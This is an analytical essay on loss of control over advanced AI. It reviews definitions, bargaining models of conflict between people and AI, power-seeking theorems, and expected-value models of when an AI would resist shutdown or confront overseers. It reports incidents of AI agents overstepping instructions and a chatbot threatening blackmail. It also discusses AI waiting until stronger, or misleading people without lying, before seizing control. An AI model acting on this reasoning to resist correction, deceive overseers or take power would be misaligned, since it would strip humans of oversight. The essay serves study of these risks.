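# Loss of control over advanced AI: capability gaps, dependence and conflict

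## What losing control of an AI means

Loss of control is a class of risk in which AI systems come to operate beyond human direction and people cannot easily restore it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) traces the worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it in the early days of computing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California now counts loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must report, and that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a risk to the whole market.

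Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control over AI is. Some think it could end in human extinction. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch a dangerous system in time. Much depends on how far AI abilities run ahead of human ones, how much people come to rely on AI, and how much AI still needs people. The disagreement is hard to follow because people use "loss of control" for anything from a deleted database to human extinction.

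### The definition and its two forms

The definition with the broadest backing comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose AI here means systems that can handle a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents.

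The word "anyone's" excludes cases in which even one person can still steer the system. The new wording also covers systems that people could bring back under control only by accepting ruinous losses, because it includes the phrase "extremely costly". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that the 2025 edition's phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether such systems counted. Nobody has put a figure on "extremely costly", and there will be borderline cases.

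Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, AI systems work against human direction, correction or shutdown. In passive loss, no AI resists, but people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer steer those decisions or take them back. Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes "adversarial" from "accidental" loss, but accidental loss is broader than passive loss because it also includes groups of AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene.

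Distinguishing an adversary from an accident matters in practice because the remedies differ. An adversary adapts to whatever responders try, so Gruetzemacher wants them to plan a series of escalating measures, from isolating one system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. An accident stops once someone breaks the link that sustains it, so automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange may be enough.

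### How bad and how lasting

Stix and colleagues tried to grade the possible outcomes. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They rate a scenario on two measures. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI from doing more damage and stopping whatever process it has already set off. (Their image is a row of falling dominoes: interrupting the harm means halting the cascade, and does not include standing the fallen ones back up.)

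The resulting scale has three bands:

| Band | What falls in it | Concrete scenarios found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Limited harm, easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | 4 |

Stix and colleagues got the $1.4 billion threshold by adjusting a 2011 figure for inflation. A US government risk assessment that year treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion. The mildest scenario they could price cost $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold. They conclude that researchers who write about loss of control do not have small failures in mind, so they reserve the term for the upper two bands. Their examples of deviation are real incidents in which a coding agent wiped a company's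 production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

The scale provides useful vocabulary, but Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence. They used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so all 12 scenarios sit on a single diagonal. With separate measures, a short, violent disaster would appear far from a modest harm that nobody can ever end. The dollar figures also measure damage, which is only loosely related to control. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, and all four of their strict scenarios end in extinction. But Gruetzemacher notes that people could also survive an irreversible loss of control as a marginal group with no say in the future.

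### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Many things can go wrong with AI while people remain fully in control of it. In misuse, a person tries to do harm with an AI, and it follows their instructions. In an ordinary malfunction, the system fails and its operators repair or restart it.

Misalignment is the concept people most often confuse with loss of control. A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. No one had intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still change it. In another example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This agent was also misaligned,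 but anyone could have switched it off.

A misaligned system gets out of control only if it is also able to undermine oversight and is deployed where it has the chance to do so. Bengio and colleagues list capability, propensity and deployment environment as separate factors, of which misalignment affects only propensity.

Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. Somebody could misuse an AI by instructing it to escape everyone's control, and then be unable to stop it. Stix and colleagues also describe what they call pure malfunction, a failure with no conflicting goal behind it. They argue that such a failure in a system with wide authority over critical infrastructure could set off a catastrophe even if researchers had solved alignment completely.

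### Three test cases

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent keeps placing orders for an hour after its operator tells it to stop, until an engineer revokes its passwords. Under the 2026 definition this is not a loss of control, because regaining control was easy. On the Apollo scale it is a deviation. The EU Code of Practice speaks of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers the hour when the agent ignored its operator. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading, since the Code elsewhere confines such risks to those with a significant impact on the EU market. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists the subversion of shutdown mechanisms without setting a minimum level of damage, so the agent may well qualify. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses the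 test of whether a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. That test gives no clear answer here, because the operator could not stop the agent but the engineer could.

None of this depends on why the agent carried on. The stop command may have been queued behind a long task, or the agent may have been working around it. The reason matters a great deal for what to expect next, because if the agent had spent the hour copying itself to other servers, revoking a password would not have stopped it. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control. It seems right to treat this agent's behaviour that way if the agent was resisting.

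Suppose no engineer can run a power grid without AI, but the AI resists nothing and the lights stay on. Whether this is loss of control depends on what control means, which most writers on the subject don't explain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control requires the power to change the goals later, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts that work toward the same goals.

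The grid's managers are in control if they can still tell the AI to supply hospitals first in a shortage and can check that it does, even though they rely heavily on it. They have passively lost control if they can no longer judge what it is doing or change its priorities, and if switching it off would mean months of blackout while a new generation of engineers learned the work. Recovery would then be possible but extremely costly, which meets the 2026 definition. The Apollo scale can't be used to rate this situation until something breaks, because no harm has yet occurred. Stix and colleagues describe a society one trigger away from disaster as being in a "state of vulnerability", and the grid may already be in that state.

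The last case is a dictator whose AI carries out every order. The 2026 definition excludes this case, however dreadful the orders are, because the dictator controls the AI. The dictator's subjects could fairly object that they have lost control of nearly everything. Chin and colleagues' view allows for this objection, because it treats control as relative to who has it and at what level, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it. But their definition is so broad that, by their own account, it covers losses of control that happened long before advanced AI. The narrower 2026 definition works better for asking when an AI would act against human control, and under it the dictator's case belongs under misuse. The case would change if the dictator ordered the AI to obey no successor and then died, because no one would then control the AI.

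### What it means for an AI to have goals

We can describe what an AI "wants" without deciding whether it feels anything. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness. Similarly, we can say an AI has a goal if its behaviour tends to bring about a certain outcome across many situations, and if it finds another route when someone blocks the first. By this definition, a chess program has the goal of winning, though few people think it cares whether it wins.

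Attributing a goal to an AI is therefore making a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. While the coin stayed put, "reach the coin" and "reach the place where the coin usually is" described the agent's behaviour equally well, and moving the coin was the only way to distinguish them. A sceptic can go further and argue that some AI systems have no stable goals, because what they steer towards changes with the prompt. For such a system, talk of goals predicts little, and so does any theory that treats the AI as a party with interests.

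The philosopher Simon Goldstein expects AI systems to be goal-directed. Part of his argument in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) is that companies want AI that can do most economically valuable work on its own, and such work requires planning towards ends. This is a reason to expect AI to have goals of some kind, but whether those goals would set it against human control needs a separate argument.

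### A model of conflict

Active loss of control has the structure of a conflict. People and an AI system have incompatible goals, and each can harm the other. People can cut the AI's power or delete it, and the AI might disable their monitoring or attack their infrastructure. A standard model of such conflicts starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon stated in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which is why two sides ever fight when war is destructive and both would do better to agree on the result in advance.

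In Fearon's illustration, two people can agree on how to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Goldstein applies the model to people and AI, with slightly different bookkeeping. Let everything at stake add up to 1. Fighting destroys a share d of it and the winner takes the rest. Let w be the AI's chance of winning (Fearon and Goldstein both write p). Then:

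- fighting is worth w(1 − d) to the AI;
- fighting is worth (1 − w)(1 − d) to people.

If each side is equally likely to win (w = 0.5) and war destroys a fifth of the stakes (d = 0.2), fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. The AI gains from any peaceful deal that gives it more than 0.4. People gain from any deal that leaves them more than 0.4, so the AI must get less than 0.6. Both sides therefore do better than war if the AI's share is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is called the bargaining range.

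In general, the range runs from w(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d). Goldstein's text mistakenly gives the upper end as (1 − w)(1 − d), which is the value of fighting to people and must be subtracted from 1 to give the AI's share. Without this correction, both ends would be 0.4 in the example, leaving no range. The paper's argument still holds with the correction.

The width of the range is the upper end minus the lower:

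1 − (1 − w)(1 − d) − w(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − w + w) = d.

The chance of winning drops out. However the odds stand, the range is exactly as wide as the share that fighting would destroy, because that share is what the two sides save by settling. With d = 0.2:

| AI's chance of winning (w) | Fighting is worth, to the AI | Fighting is worth, to people | AI shares that beat war for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
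| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

A deal that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning always lies inside the range. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) shows that both sides do better with this deal than with war. The AI gets w for certain instead of w(1 − d) on average, and people gain in the same way.

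A deal can be better than war and still be bad for people. In the bottom row, they keep between 8 and 28 per cent of what is at stake, which may be far less than they had before the AI existed. The present arrangement can also lie outside the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. An AI that holds nothing today and has an even chance of winning would do better to fight than to accept that arrangement, although it would do better still with an offer of 45 per cent.

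Fearon names three assumptions behind the result: there is one true chance of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the stakes are divisible, so a deal can fall anywhere in the range. Goldstein also limits the analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. People who step on an anthill do not bargain with the ants, because they lose next to nothing by fighting. With a power gap that large, d in the formula shrinks towards zero and the range narrows to a small interval around w.

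The assumption that the prize can be divided looks like the weak point, since some prizes seem to be all or nothing. Fearon answers that money, side deals or a lottery can usually create a middle ground, and mentions Mafia bosses who drew lots for construction contracts to avoid a war between families. Powell (2006) goes further and finds that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. A coin toss gives each side its chance of winning without the destruction of a war. It remains unclear whether the loser would respect the result.

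The assumption about gambling is more doubtful for an AI. Fearon defends it by observing that leaders of states normally want to keep their territory and power, which is no evidence about an AI. An AI might have a goal that needs at least 0.7 of the stakes, so that any smaller share is useless to it. At even odds, with d = 0.2, fighting gives it a 50 per cent chance of getting 0.8, which is enough. People will not offer it more than 0.6, so no peaceful division is better than war for both sides. A coin toss for the whole prize would restore a deal that both prefer to war, but again only if the loser could be relied on to honour the result.

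If the two sides can use a lottery, the result that some deal is better for both than war holds more widely than it first appears, and both sides can work this out before fighting. Wars still happen, and Fearon's main explanations are that each side may misjudge the other's strength and that neither may be able to trust the other to keep a bargain. If a better deal always exists, a war between people and an AI would also need explaining, but whether either of Fearon's explanations would apply is a further question.

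## Why an AI might act against human control

The bargaining model begins with an AI and people whose goals already conflict. The usual argument for expecting such a conflict has four premises:

1. The AI makes plans to reach its goals and acts on them.
2. Some of those goals reach far into the future and differ from what people want.
3. Power and survival help with most goals of that kind.
4. Seizing power or escaping shutdown looks better to the AI than its best peaceful option.

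An AI that meets all four has a reason to work against human control, even if nobody gave it a goal of harming people. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made this argument prominent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to a longer version that ends in existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of this happening by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 at more than 10 per cent. These were rough personal estimates, and Carlsmith has since written that the paper paid too little attention to the trade-offs behind the fourth premise.

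### Plans and distant goals

The first premise requires more than intelligence. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists four conditions on how the AI works. It must be able to search for plans and choose between them. Its behaviour must come from such planning, which doesn't follow from the ability, since a language model can write a good plan without choosing its own words by planning. It must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. And its search must turn up the option of going rogue, which is Carlsmith's term for seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended. An earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), illustrates this last condition with the example of someone fetching coffee, who doesn't normally consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it.

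The AI must also care about how its actions affect the world, and care over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, gains nothing by spending a week breaking into other people's computers.

Carlsmith expects developers to build AI that meets most of these conditions, for much the same commercial reasons Goldstein gives. The time condition is the least certain. Many useful tasks are short, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about the unlimited future. But some customers will want help growing a business over five years, and long-range concerns could arise by accident. For example, an AI that learned to avoid causing harm might come to care about harm in the distant future.

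Some AI systems may have no overall goals, because training might instead produce habits that are triggered by certain situations and compete to determine what the system does. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply that a network can learn to plan internally even if its training method involves no explicit planning. They think planning is so useful that any AI with abilities far beyond ours would be able to do it. They add that even an AI that doesn't plan could seek power out of habit, because training selects habits for their usefulness. This second argument is weaker, because a habit of collecting resources in small tasks need not grow into an attempt to control a country's servers. They concede that AI driven by habits may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, as may AI with closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight rather than maximising pleasure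 everywhere and for all time.

Distant goals lead to conflict only if they also differ from ours. They can differ because developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick, so it learned to turn the red brick on its end. Goals can also differ because training produces one that matches the intended goal only in familiar settings, as happened with the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot.

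The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that such things happen but doubts that they support such a large conclusion. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the AI would have to be far more misaligned, either caring far too little about human disempowerment or caring so much about something else that it outweighed the disempowerment. The known examples involve very simple systems, and language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

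This exchange is good evidence that the model knew the right answer, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the power. Bostrom and others have warned that an AI could understand human values perfectly well and still pursue something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), Thorstad allows that a highly intelligent AI might be unmoved by moral reasons, but insists that people who expect this must argue for it, which seems fair. How well training shapes what an AI pursues is largely an empirical question, and the behaviour of models in tests provides some evidence.

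### Why power and survival would help

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with many other goals. Survival is the standard example. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Money, computing power and information also help with many goals. Bostrom concluded that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably seek many of the same instrumental ones.

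Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this idea mathematically. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to another state, and receives that state's reward. A reward n steps away is multiplied by βⁿ, where β is the discount factor, so an agent with β close to 1 values future rewards almost as much as present ones. An optimal agent chooses the actions that maximize its total discounted reward. The model represents shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave.

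Turner and colleagues asked what optimal agents would have in common if the same rewards were assigned to states in different ways. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. The states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent maximizes only its long-run average reward. Being switched off carries the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred assignments. The agent does not fear death. It usually avoids shutdown because staying on leaves more states where the highest reward might be.

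They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Leaving out the reward for the state it already occupies, and rescaling so that long futures don't produce huge numbers, they get:

power of a state = ((1 − β) / β) × average of (best achievable value − reward for the current state)

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

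The main theorems of Turner and colleagues compare the futures open to an agent after each of two actions. If the first action's futures include a copy of the second's, with the states relabelled, then under some further conditions at least as many ways of distributing the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. In this sense "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, though "most" can mean as little as half. Turner and colleagues also prove that, for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if other lasting states are within reach. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

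The proofs cover optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the results to generalise, but they acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that developers try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random.

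Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time. Tarsney defines one position as giving an AI more power than another if the AI could bring about every mix of outcomes available from the other position, and some further ones. An AI with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. By this definition, an AI has more power running than switched off, because a running AI can still do nothing but can also do many other things.

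The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful, because being able to get what you want is useful by definition. Tarsney accepts that the mathematics is elementary but finds a nontrivial consequence. If the stronger position widens the AI's options in every direction, any AI that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

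In real choices, each option usually gives an AI some power that the others don't. An AI that copies itself to a rented server, for example, escapes its developers but loses the use of their chips. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and describe something most agents would pursue, so in many situations we can't predict what an AI will do without knowing its goals. Prediction is easier when an AI could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost anything that its other options offer.

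Thorstad thinks that even a sound theorem of this kind would fall well short of establishing the argument's conclusion. Power could be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it, and agents could pursue some power without pursuing enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. In the 2024 version, he raised five objections to theorems about power-seeking. In the 2026 version, he keeps two of them, adds a third, and also challenges the informal case for expecting severely misaligned AI.

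One of the surviving objections is that Turner and colleagues proved a result about avoiding shutdown, while the argument depends on a claim about disempowering humanity. The gap is large if the conclusion is existential catastrophe. It is smaller if the conclusion is active loss of control, which includes an AI working against its own shutdown whether or not it wants to rule anyone. The theorem at least concerns the relevant kind of behaviour, although an AI that resists shutdown and fails has not escaped human control.

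Thorstad's other surviving objection replaces the shutdown state with an imaginary Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then make AI safe by giving it a Dreamland to enter. Alternatively, a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike and value them about as much as being switched off, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

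The second answer seems right, and it weakens the counting argument more than the premise. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid shutdown, because it can't work on the cure in either case. This reason comes from the goal itself, so it doesn't depend on counting reward functions, and it applies only to goals that the AI's own continued work would advance.

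The new objection in 2026 is that counting the bad ways to reshuffle an agent's values doesn't show how likely any of them is. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but Thorstad was never at much risk of becoming that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad orderings without making any of them more likely. Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with the similar point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, yet cars from a factory usually work. How reassuring this is depends on whether AI developers control their systems' goals as well as carmakers control assembly, which Carlsmith regards as an open question.

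Nathaniel Sharadin challenges the third premise in another way. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary, he argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Extreme power would therefore have to help an AI more than moderate power does, not just more than having none, and Sharadin argues that in general it doesn't. An AI managing a pension fund needs data and computing power, but it is hard to see what it would gain from controlling all the world's computers. Specialised work may also advance a goal better than a general search for power, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks.

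Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the costs of seeking power would be low for an AI far more capable than people, while the benefits could be very high because nobody could then interfere with its goal. More resources are nearly always of some use for an open-ended goal. An AI could also do specialised work and seek power, just as people look after their health in other ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

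The reply is convincing for an AI with open-ended goals and a large advantage over people. It is a much weaker answer to Sharadin if the goal is closed-ended or the attempt would take a lot of resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say there are strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, but Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks we want done are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be worthwhile. So the third premise depends a good deal on the kind of goal the second premise attributes to the AI.

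Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also offer a fallback argument that doesn't depend on any claim about instrumental goals. If aliens able to enslave us were on their way to Earth, we would be alarmed even if every theory about their motives had turned out to be wrong. This is a good reason to be cautious about building powerful AI whose goals we don't understand, but it doesn't establish how likely such an AI is to turn against us.

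### When seizing power looks better

Power may be useful to an AI without being worth what it takes to get. Carlsmith therefore compares the AI's best rogue option with its best peaceful one. The comparison depends on how likely the rogue option is to succeed and on four attitudes:

- satisfaction, which is how good the peaceful option is by the AI's standards;
- ambition, which is how much it values the power it would gain;
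- inhibition, which is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way;
- failure aversion, which is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she has to hide abroad under a new name. She may stay honest because she likes her job, because $10 million is worth little to her as a fugitive, because she thinks stealing is wrong, or because she fears prison. Any one of these reasons might be enough.

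If the AI simply maximises its expected value, these attitudes fit into one inequality. Write w, as before, for the AI's chance of winning. Going rogue is better for the AI when

w > (peace − failure) / (success − failure),

where each word stands for the value of that outcome to the AI, and success is what remains after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, supplies a simple model from which to get some of these values. An AI earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. As long as people control it, they shut it down for good with probability h at each step, after which it earns nothing. It can instead confront them, which in this model means permanently removing their power to shut it down. Confrontation uses up one step and may carry a further one-off cost. (Saklakov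 writes γ for β and p for h.)

An AI that stays under control can expect

1 + β(1 − h) + β²(1 − h)² + … = 1 / (1 − β(1 − h)).

With β = 0.99 and h = 0.01, this comes to 1 / 0.0199, or about 50.25. An AI that confronts people at once gets

β + β² + β³ + … − cost = β / (1 − β) − cost,

which is 99 minus the cost. The AI does better by confronting people as long as this costs it less than 48.75. In other words, it would give up nearly half of what it stands to win in order to remove a 1 per cent risk at each step.

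But Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability w, that failure pays nothing, and that the attempt has no other cost. Confrontation is then worth 99w, which is more than 50.25 only if w is above about 51 per cent. The less often people shut the AI down, the better its odds must be:

| Chance of shutdown per step (h) | Value of staying under control | Chance of success the AI needs (w) |
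| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 51% |
| 0.001 | 90.99 | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 99.02 | Confrontation never pays |

In the bottom row, even certain success isn't worth the single step of reward that the AI gives up by confronting.

An AI's patience (β) matters as much as the risk of shutdown (h). The chance of success it needs before confronting people is roughly (1 − β) / (1 − β + h), so the outcome depends on how h compares with the AI's impatience, 1 − β. If β rises from 0.99 to 0.999 while h stays at 0.01, success is worth 999 and staying under control about 91, so the AI needs a 9 per cent chance of success. In Saklakov's examples, an AI with β = 0.5 never confronts people, even if it faces a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at every step. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI ends up with short-term or long-term goals.

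The other attitudes on Carlsmith's list also change the odds the AI needs. Failure might be worse for the AI than an ordinary shutdown, perhaps because its developers would undo its earlier work. With β = 0.99 and h = 0.01, if failure is worth −50 instead of 0, the AI needs a 67 per cent chance of success. If failure is worth 0 but the AI's dislike of deceiving people lowers the value of winning by 20, it needs a 64 per cent chance. Modest inhibitions can therefore deter an AI with a moderate chance of success, but they would not stop one that is nearly certain to win.

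The table is not a reason to stop switching AI systems off. Saklakov leaves out any harm a misaligned AI does while it keeps running. The chance of shutdown and the chance of success are also unlikely to be independent, since overseers who watch closely enough to shut an AI down often would probably be harder to defeat.

Saklakov draws stronger conclusions than the model supports. Saklakov claims that a misaligned AI has an incentive to take over for "almost all reward functions", based on work by Turner and colleagues. But their general result covers at least half of the ways of assigning rewards, and it is about avoiding shutdown, which may not require a takeover. In Saklakov's model, a misaligned AI also has reason to stay peaceful if the penalty for confrontation is 50. The theorem that an aligned AI never confronts people is true, but only because the model represents alignment as a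 penalty greater than any possible gain.

Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by confronting people, and people know this, they will shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. In this game, people can only trust the AI or strike, and they cannot offer it a peaceful option it would prefer.

The older argument for AI takeover avoids most of these trade-offs by assuming that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Carlsmith points out that failure aversion then stops mattering, because the AI is almost sure to succeed, and that inhibitions matter less, because the AI can probably find a route they don't rule out. An AI that won't lie, for instance, might mislead people in some way that it doesn't count as lying. The AI then only needs to see some benefit, however slight, in having taken over compared with its best alternative.

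Carlsmith illustrates this with Bostrom's example of an AI that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The plan makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside. Carlsmith notes that it would look much less attractive if the attempt carried even a 1 per cent risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip.

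An AI might have reason not to seize control even if it could win easily. Carlsmith compares this to a peaceful, flourishing kingdom that you might be glad to receive, but not if the only way to take it is to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. In a reply to the 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI might buy far more paperclips by selling its labour lawfully than by fighting, since other AI systems, as well as people, would have reason to resist a violent takeover. One response is that an AI could also gain control without violence or lawbreaking, for instance through persuasion, which Barnett's argument was not meant to cover.

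An AI with only a moderate chance of success may also do better to wait if it expects to become more capable. It could cooperate for now and confront people later, when its chances are better, so its good behaviour today would be weak evidence about what it would do later. In Saklakov's model, the AI has no reason to wait because its chances of success and the downsides of confrontation never change. It either confronts people at once or never does.

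## How a capability gap changes the danger

Whether an AI gains by resisting human control depends heavily on its chance of success, w. That chance depends on the capability gap, which is the difference between the AI's abilities and those of the people facing it. The common picture of one machine being cleverer than one person is misleading about both which abilities matter and who is involved.

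### Which abilities, and whose

Only abilities that would help decide a contest between an AI and humans count toward the gap. Goldstein expects AI with human-level power to be able to carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons. An AI that only wants to avoid shutdown might need much less, such as the ability to break into a server or talk an employee into leaving a connection open. The relevant human abilities are noticing that something is wrong, tracing it to a particular system and cutting that system off. An AI that proves theorems better than any mathematician doesn't create this kind of gap unless the same skill helps it find flaws in the software that confines it.

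Goldstein's analysis is meant to apply whether the AI side is a single very capable system, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union, company or government made up of different systems. Weaker systems would have to act together, and Goldstein suggests that they could combine their preferences through online polls, pool resources with digital money and use cyberattacks to punish systems that refused to take part. People would have the help of any AI that still worked for them.

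How many copies of an AI turn against its developer can matter more than how capable the AI is. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model, each able to do the work of one security analyst. If 100 copies turn against the developer while the other 9,900 keep guarding its computers, the rogue copies are outnumbered 99 to 1. But if training gave every copy the same unwanted goal, all 10,000 might turn at once, leaving the developer with only its human staff and any other AI it has.

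A proposal from October 2026 compares AI with the means of controlling it, rather than with human abilities in general. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a "capability-control gap" at each moment as

gap = κ − control capacity,

where κ is the capability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. (They write C with a subscript for both quantities.) Control capacity is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. It covers prevention only, and they treat recovery after a catastrophe separately.

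This is closer to what determines w than a comparison of test scores is. A country with many skilled engineers has little control capacity if none of them can see what an AI is doing or has the authority to stop it. But neither quantity has an agreed measure, so Sienicki and Sienicki treat the subtraction as shorthand for a comparison that nobody can yet make numerically.

A widening gap between AI capability and people's capacity to control it does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. Suppose both could be scored on one scale, with the gap defined as AI capability minus control capacity. If AI capability rises from 20 to 40 over a year while control capacity rises from 60 to 70, the gap rises from −40 to −30, but control still has a comfortable margin. If the gap instead stays at +10 for years, the situation is unsafe throughout, even though it isn't getting worse. Control could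 also become inadequate before an AI surpasses people in every field, since a more limited system could be hard to control if people deployed it widely enough or connected it to important decisions.

### Weaker, comparable and far stronger AI

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a wide middle range of AI power. Below that range, AI poses little risk to humanity, and above it, AI may have no need to bargain. The model helps explain these limits, and the table gives the share of what is at stake that people could keep under deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

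| The AI is | Its chance of winning (w) | Share destroyed by fighting (d) | Shares people could keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| far weaker | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| comparable | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| stronger | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| far stronger, and fighting is cheap | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| far stronger, but fighting is costly | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.21 |

People would lose almost nothing by switching off a far weaker AI, so they have no need to offer it anything. The AI might still resist. In the bargaining model, an AI with nothing to lose would take even a 1 per cent chance of winning. The prospect of losing something, such as the reward it expects from continuing to run, deters a weak AI.

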